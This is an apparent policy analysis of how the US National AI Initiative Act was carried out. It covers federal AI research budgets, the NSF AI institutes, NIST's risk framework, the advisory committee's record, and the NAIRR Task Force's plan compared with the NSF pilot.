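A larger budget total can reflect more research or a broader definition of AI. The $3.1 billion that the administration requested for 2024 is about 70% more than GovWin's figure of $1.8 billion for 2023, yet NITRD put the increase at 19.2%. The most likely explanation is that the later total included defence research and the earlier one did not.

NSTC has also published two totals for fiscal 2024, just under $3.0 billion in its 2024 supplement and about $3.9 billion in its 2026 supplement. Some of the gap is expected because the first total used enacted budgets, while the second used actual budgets and included supplementary funds. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also changed its count. It classed 30.5% of its research on large-scale data as AI in each of the three years covered by the earlier supplement, and 40.3% in each of the three years covered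 by the later one. These constant shares suggest that NIH applied a formula instead of adding up projects. Its 2024 spending on large-scale data research differed by only about 1% between the two supplements, but the amount it counted as AI rose by a third, from $400 million to $535 million.

The Energy Department's AI total for 2024 more than doubled between the same two supplements, while its overall spending on computing research rose by about a tenth. Officials may have had good reasons for reclassifying projects, since machine learning was spreading through biology and physics in these years. But the reclassification makes growth in the reported totals weak evidence that the order or the act led to new research. The totals also cannot show whether agencies avoided duplicating each other's work, which was a main purpose of coordinating them.

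### The research institutes and the risk framework

Congress gave two of the act's best-known programmes to single agencies. One of them, the AI Research Institutes, went to NSF. NSF had made the first seven awards in August 2020, before the act became law, so the act gave an existing programme a basis in statute. Rounds in 2021 and 2023 brought the number of institutes to 25. Each brings together universities and other partners to work on a theme such as farming, education or weather.

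NSF and its partner agencies put $118.5 million into the institutes in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, and requested $72.3 million for 2025. About two-thirds of the drop in 2024 came from the Agriculture Department, whose contribution fell from $40 million to $8 million. Yearly figures can jump when agencies make several five-year awards at once, so the drop may not mean that institutes lost money. In July 2025 NSF announced another $100 million for five institutes and a shared hub. NSTC's 2026 supplement lists the institutes among its "important investments" but does not give their number or budget.

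NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks after the act's deadline. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and it divides their work into four functions: govern (set responsibilities), map (identify a system's risks in its setting), measure (test for those risks) and manage (decide which to treat first).

The Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The act limits such a revision because it requires the framework to set common definitions for aspects of trustworthy AI, including fairness and bias. NIST can reword the passages on those subjects, but only Congress can remove the requirement to cover them.

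### Coordination without money or authority

These records support the criticism that the act set up coordination without money or authority. The Select Committee could not move funds or compel an agency, and the Initiative Office had few staff. Some remaining duties no longer make sense. For example, the 2019 order still requires the Select Committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker, though OSTP told GAO that the council no longer exists.

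The order and the act gave agencies a lasting common framework. ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), from a Washington technology-policy institute, traces the strategic plan through the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations and says it "has always reflected the priorities of the administration". Each president changed the plan's content but kept the document. NITRD's spending categories have also lasted, and without them even a rough comparison of the 2026 request with earlier ones would be impossible.

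The reply is strongest for work that one agency could do with its own staff and budget. NSF funded the institutes, and NIST finished the framework almost on time. The reply is weaker for duties that agencies shared, because the budget reports came out months late and the latest plan appears to be overdue. This fits the Stanford researchers' finding of weak central leadership, though the overdue plan could also be a political choice, because an administration that has just published its own Action Plan has little reason to hurry a second document on the same subject.

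### The Action Plan, the AI adviser and the Genesis Mission

The 2025 Action Plan used some of the act's arrangements for coordination. OSTP led the drafting and oversees the results, and many of the recommendations went to agencies with duties under the act, including NSF, NIST and the Energy Department. The plan also asked the machine-learning subcommittee to recommend quality standards for scientific data used to train AI. In the CSIS interview *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, Kratsios traced the plan's origins to the 2019 order. But the plan came from a January 2025 executive order, and Trump did not need the act to produce it.

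The act does not create the post of White House AI adviser, which Trump gave to David Sacks, a technology investor. According to GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a directory updated in October 2026, Sacks worked part-time and stepped down in March when he reached the position's 130-day limit. GovCIO reports that Trump has since chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials who report directly to the president and his chief of staff. The name follows a September 2026 order for agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The National AI Initiative keeps its legal name because an order cannot rename a programme that Congress named in a statute.

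The new group is to coordinate the government's relations with AI companies, consumers and public interest groups, a job that overlaps with the Initiative Office's duties as a contact point.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is closer to the research coordination Congress had in mind. It pools federal scientific data and computing power to speed up research with AI. Scientific American reported in January 2026 that the Energy Department and its 17 national laboratories were leading it and that other agencies would join later. Trump ordered his science adviser to bring those agencies in through the NSTC, the Select Committee's parent body. The Mission has separate leadership, under Dario Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science.

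In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, nearly twice the $2.8 billion requested for all federal AI research in fiscal 2026. The announcement is not an appropriation, however, and the two sums may overlap or cover different periods.

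## What the Advisory Committee and the NAIRR Task Force did

Congress gave outside experts a role in two of the act's bodies. The Advisory Committee was a standing body with a broad remit, while the Task Force was temporary and studied only whether and how to build the NAIRR. NSF now runs a much smaller version of what the Task Force designed. The Advisory Committee advised on many more subjects, but with few visible results, and its last known meeting was in January 2025.

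### The Advisory Committee's remit and members

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce must choose committee members with a broad range of expertise, including people from universities, companies, nonprofits, civil rights groups and federal laboratories. Some of the committee's 13 topics concern AI in general, such as American competitiveness and "progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks. Others concern the National AI Initiative itself, including whether its funding is balanced, how well officials manage it and whether it needs updating. The list also includes cooperation with allies and benefits for rural and tribal communities.

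The committee's chair had to set up a subcommittee on law enforcement to advise the president on bias, including whether police use of facial recognition needs more oversight. The subcommittee also advises on data security, ways to adopt AI while limiting abuse, and legal standards that protect privacy, civil rights and disability rights.

The committee's first report was due by 1 January 2022, but the Commerce Department did not announce any members until 14 April, so the committee could not have met the deadline. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists 12 people from companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Anthropic. Seven came from universities and eight from nonprofits, a trade association and a trade union institute. None came from a federal laboratory. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI,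 chaired the committee, and James Manyika of Google was her deputy.

The subcommittee took longer to set up. In autumn 2022 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, was still asking the committee to establish it. CAIDP also wanted the committee to publish the documents its members were using and to justify hiring a private contractor to write its report. The subcommittee's first annual report is dated February 2024, more than three years after the act became law.

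### What came of the recommendations

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) delivered its first report in May 2023, 16 months late. In the report's opening letter to President Biden, NAIAC (2023) wrote that AI "now dominates the public discourse", a dramatic change in the year since the committee's launch. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* groups the recommendations under trustworthy AI, research, international cooperation and the workforce.

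The advisory committee recommended filling vacant AI posts in the White House, starting with the director of the Initiative Office, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal commentary site. Wade Shen was director by October 2023. This is the closest match between the committee's advice and a later event, but the act already required OSTP to appoint a director, so OSTP may have filled the post without the committee's advice.

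The committee also wanted the government to promote NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for example through its purchasing rules and conditions on federal funding. The framework is still voluntary, and by July 2025 the White House was asking NIST to remove parts of it.

A third recommendation, from November 2023, was to improve monitoring of AI's emerging risks through reports of adverse events. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 includes incident reporting, but nothing public connects the bill to the committee's advice, and many other people had proposed the idea.

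By May 2024 the committee had held 26 public sessions and interviewed more than 70 experts, by its own count (NAIAC, 2024). NIST's archive, *NAIAC* (2025), lists 19 sets of recommendations dated between August 2023 and September 2024. Their subjects include AI literacy, government purchasing, safety, and jobs for people with criminal records. Two sets from February 2024 would have narrowed the exceptions that let agencies leave certain law enforcement tools and common commercial products out of their public inventories of AI uses. The last set, on field tests of AI tools for police, came from the law enforcement subcommittee and passed in July 2024, according to a committee agenda (NAIAC, 2024).

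The effect of this advice is hard to trace because the Select Committee, which must consider the recommendations, does not have to reply in writing or publish a list of what officials accepted. Some of the committee's work also depended on policies that did not last, such as Biden's executive order on AI, which members supported in a November 2023 statement and Trump revoked 14 months later.

The committee seems to have done least on the topics that only it was supposed to cover. None of the 19 titles mentions the National AI Initiative, its budget or its strategic plan. The committee's annual reports may discuss them, but the first came out in May 2023, the same month the Select Committee published its plan, so members could hardly have reviewed progress under that plan. The Stanford researchers who checked the 2019 order had left the act to the committee, so neither group published a check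 of each of the act's requirements.

### The committee since January 2025

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the committee voted for a draft report addressed to his administration. The law firm Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) describes ten priority areas and says the members hoped to start a dialogue with the new administration's AI officials. The surviving copy of the report (NAIAC, 2025) is marked as a draft, and no final version appears to be public. The January meeting is the committee's latest on record.

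The advisory committee still formally exists. The Secretary of Commerce closed 14 of the department's discretionary advisory committees on 28 February 2025, but he could not have closed this one in the same way, because a statute requires it. In September 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* still listed it without the "terminated" label used for the closed ones.

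NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated on 22 July 2026, suggests that little is happening on the committee. It shows no scheduled meetings and gives an email address for requesting a list of members. It also invites nominations and says that members may have to advise on subjects from the AI Action Plan.

Members serve three-year terms and can serve two in a row if the secretary agrees, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, which announced four more members under Biden. The terms of the original 27 therefore ended around April 2025 unless the secretary renewed them. The department does not appear to have announced any renewals or new appointments since. Meanwhile, Trump named the first members of his science council in March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*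 (2026).

The committee may have missed another deadline. Counting three years from its first report, the next was due by May 2026, and no new one appears to have come out. But if the committee's *Year-Two Insights Report*, published in May 2024, satisfied the requirement, the next is due by May 2027.

### The Task Force's plan for the NAIRR

OSTP and NSF launched the Task Force on 10 June 2021, about six weeks after the deadline for appointing its members. It had four government officials, four academics and four members from private organisations. The officials included a co-chair from each of the two agencies. The academics included Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford HAI, and Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The members from private organisations included Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud, and Oren Etzioni, head of the nonprofit Allen Institute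 for AI.

The task force held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. Its interim report of May 2022 (NAIRR Task Force, 2022) set out preliminary recommendations. The final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (NAIRR Task Force, 2023), was due six months later but came out in January 2023, about two months late. The task force concluded that the NAIRR was feasible and advisable, mainly because large companies, rich universities and national laboratories had most of the computing power and data needed for advanced AI research, which left other researchers behind.

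The plan would have cost about $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion was for computing, data, software and training, with a new $750 million round every two years to keep the equipment current. Running the system would cost about $60 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million.

A majority of the Task Force, but not all of its members, chose NSF as the NAIRR's administrative home. NSF would fund an independent, non-governmental operator to manage daily work. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies, chaired by the director of the Initiative Office, would set the direction and choose the suppliers. The operator would connect computers and data belonging to universities, national laboratories and companies, and would not own most of the computers itself. Researchers would reach these resources through a single website. Separate boards would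 advise the operator on science, technology and ethics, and a committee of users would report researchers' needs.

Most users would be researchers and students at American universities, nonprofits and government bodies. Small companies could take part if they held certain federal research grants. Other companies would get limited access for research in the public interest. A teacher could request about $1,000 of computing for a class and get an answer within two weeks, while larger projects would go to review panels that met every three months. Users could pay for extra time if the system had room. Everyone would need yearly training on privacy and civil rights. Sensitive data would stay in a separate secure zone.

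At launch, the system was to have capacity for 50,000 researchers to use 1,000 hours each on a machine with four graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. At full operation, it could serve 150,000 researchers, or half as many while leaving room for up to 120 teams a year to work at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a scale leading companies have long since passed.

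The Task Force based its rough budget estimate on one agency's spending on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. It added an allowance for unmet demand and arrived at about $53 million per 1,000 users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would pay for about 42,000 users, far fewer than 150,000. Cheaper equipment and smaller allocations for students could explain some of the difference. The Task Force also assumed that an average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as other scientists who use advanced machines, which may be too little for people training large models.

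### From the plan to the pilot

The plan first called for Congress to authorise and fund the NAIRR, and the Task Force supplied a draft bill. Versions of the CREATE AI Act passed the House Science Committee in 2024 and 2026, but neither appears to have become law. The Task Force had also suggested running a pilot alongside the main project. NSF launched one in January 2024, and for more than two years it was the only NAIRR in operation.

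The pilot relied largely on existing equipment and donated resources. In its call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF counted 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The partners contributed computing, data, models and software. In its first 18 months, the pilot served more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states.

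NSF used the same call to look for a permanent operator, citing a recommendation in the AI Action Plan. It offered a single award of up to $35 million over five years. The winner could not use the money to buy or run the main computers, or to hold competitions to choose suppliers. NSF will review the operator's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won, with Stanzione's Texas centre as its partner. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) put the number of teams and educators served by then at about 900, in all 50 states. NSF reported more than 800 research projects and said the new centre would gradually take over suitable parts of the pilot. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's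 AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

| | Task Force plan, 2023 | NAIRR in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | No statute of its own; an NSF-led programme |
| Operating budget | About $60 million a year | Up to $35 million over five years |
| Computing and data | $2.25 billion over six years | Federally funded systems and contributions from private partners |
| Operator | Independent, non-governmental | San Diego Supercomputer Center, with the Texas centre |
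| Reach | 50,000 researchers at launch | About 900 teams and educators in two and a half years |

The last row compares individuals with teams, and NSF says the pilot has reached thousands of people. The NAIRR is still far smaller than the Task Force intended. The operator will receive about a ninth of the planned amount, although it has fewer duties. NSF is funding some related work separately, including a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs that it announced in August 2026.

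The NAIRR's aims have changed too. One of the Task Force's four goals was to increase the diversity of AI researchers, and the operator was to build diversity and inclusion into all its work. NSF's 2025 goals include expanding and training the workforce but omit diversity. Trustworthy AI has become "AI interpretability, security, and trust". Bruch quotes the new centre's deputy director as saying it is aligned with the Genesis Mission. These changes probably helped the project survive a change of president, but researchers at poorly funded colleges have lost an explicit commitment.

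### Would the NAIRR strengthen the cloud companies?

The main objection to the NAIRR predates the Task Force's reports. In October 2021 two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), sent the Task Force a joint critique. They argued that shared computing would subsidise the large technology companies that control the infrastructure, not make access more democratic. According to FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, they wanted the government to pause the launch. In April 2024, after the pilot had begun, Sarah Myers West of AI Now was still sceptical in an interview for Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

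Supporters replied that researchers already depended on these companies. *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, an opinion article in The Hill, argued that a public research cloud would widen access to computing and data and encourage basic, non-commercial work. Stanford HAI (2022) supported the NAIRR for similar reasons but warned against admitting small businesses at launch, because commercial research was already better funded and the country had 31.7 million small businesses. It had an interest in the outcome, since its co-director sat on the Task Force and its researchers would be eligible to use the system.

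Both sides could find support in the Task Force's plan. It called for a mix of suppliers, at least six awards in each round and a limit of $200 million per award, which would help prevent one company from dominating. But it also called for the operator to negotiate discounted contracts with commercial clouds. It suggested building on existing programmes, including CloudBank, an NSF portal to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. In *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, Cary had also advised using CloudBank, even though he wanted the NAIRR to help developers whom the market served badly.

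Because companies donate resources to the pilot, the objection that taxpayers are subsidising them has less force than it would under the $2.6 billion plan. Dependence on the companies is a greater concern, because they can stop donating, and students who learn on their systems may keep using them. Some public money also goes into making the donated systems usable. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes an NSF award to support pilot users on NVIDIA's cloud platform. NSF's recent announcements do not give the share of the pilot's computing that comes from companies, which would be the best measure of dependence on them.

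Government-owned machines would reduce dependence on cloud providers, but the government would still have to buy chips, and Congress has not provided the kind of budget this would require. Pausing the project, as the critics wanted, would have avoided new ties to the companies but left researchers without the access the pilot gave them.

### A narrow question and a broad one

The Task Force's deadlines helped. It delivered a detailed plan within two years of its launch, and it finished before the change of president that preceded the Advisory Committee's long silence. Congress also told it exactly what the plan had to contain, so readers could check whether it had done its job. These advantages don't necessarily mean that temporary bodies with one question work better than permanent ones with many.

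Two cases are too few to show whether the bodies' different results came from their structure or their subject. Few members of Congress oppose giving scientists more computing power, but many oppose limits on police use of AI. The Task Force's most important recommendation, a law providing $2.6 billion, has had no more success than most of the Advisory Committee's proposals. NSF could start a pilot with its own programmes and donated equipment, while many of the committee's ideas needed OMB, the president or Congress to change rules for other people.

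NSF's part in the Task Force may matter more than the deadlines. NSF supplied a co-chair, was recommended in the final report as the NAIRR's home, and already funded much of the equipment that the pilot used. It had therefore helped write the plan it had to carry out, and it stood to gain from it. The Advisory Committee had no such partner. NIST gave it administrative support, but its advice went to the president and the Initiative Office, and by 2025 the president had changed and the office had almost disappeared from public view.
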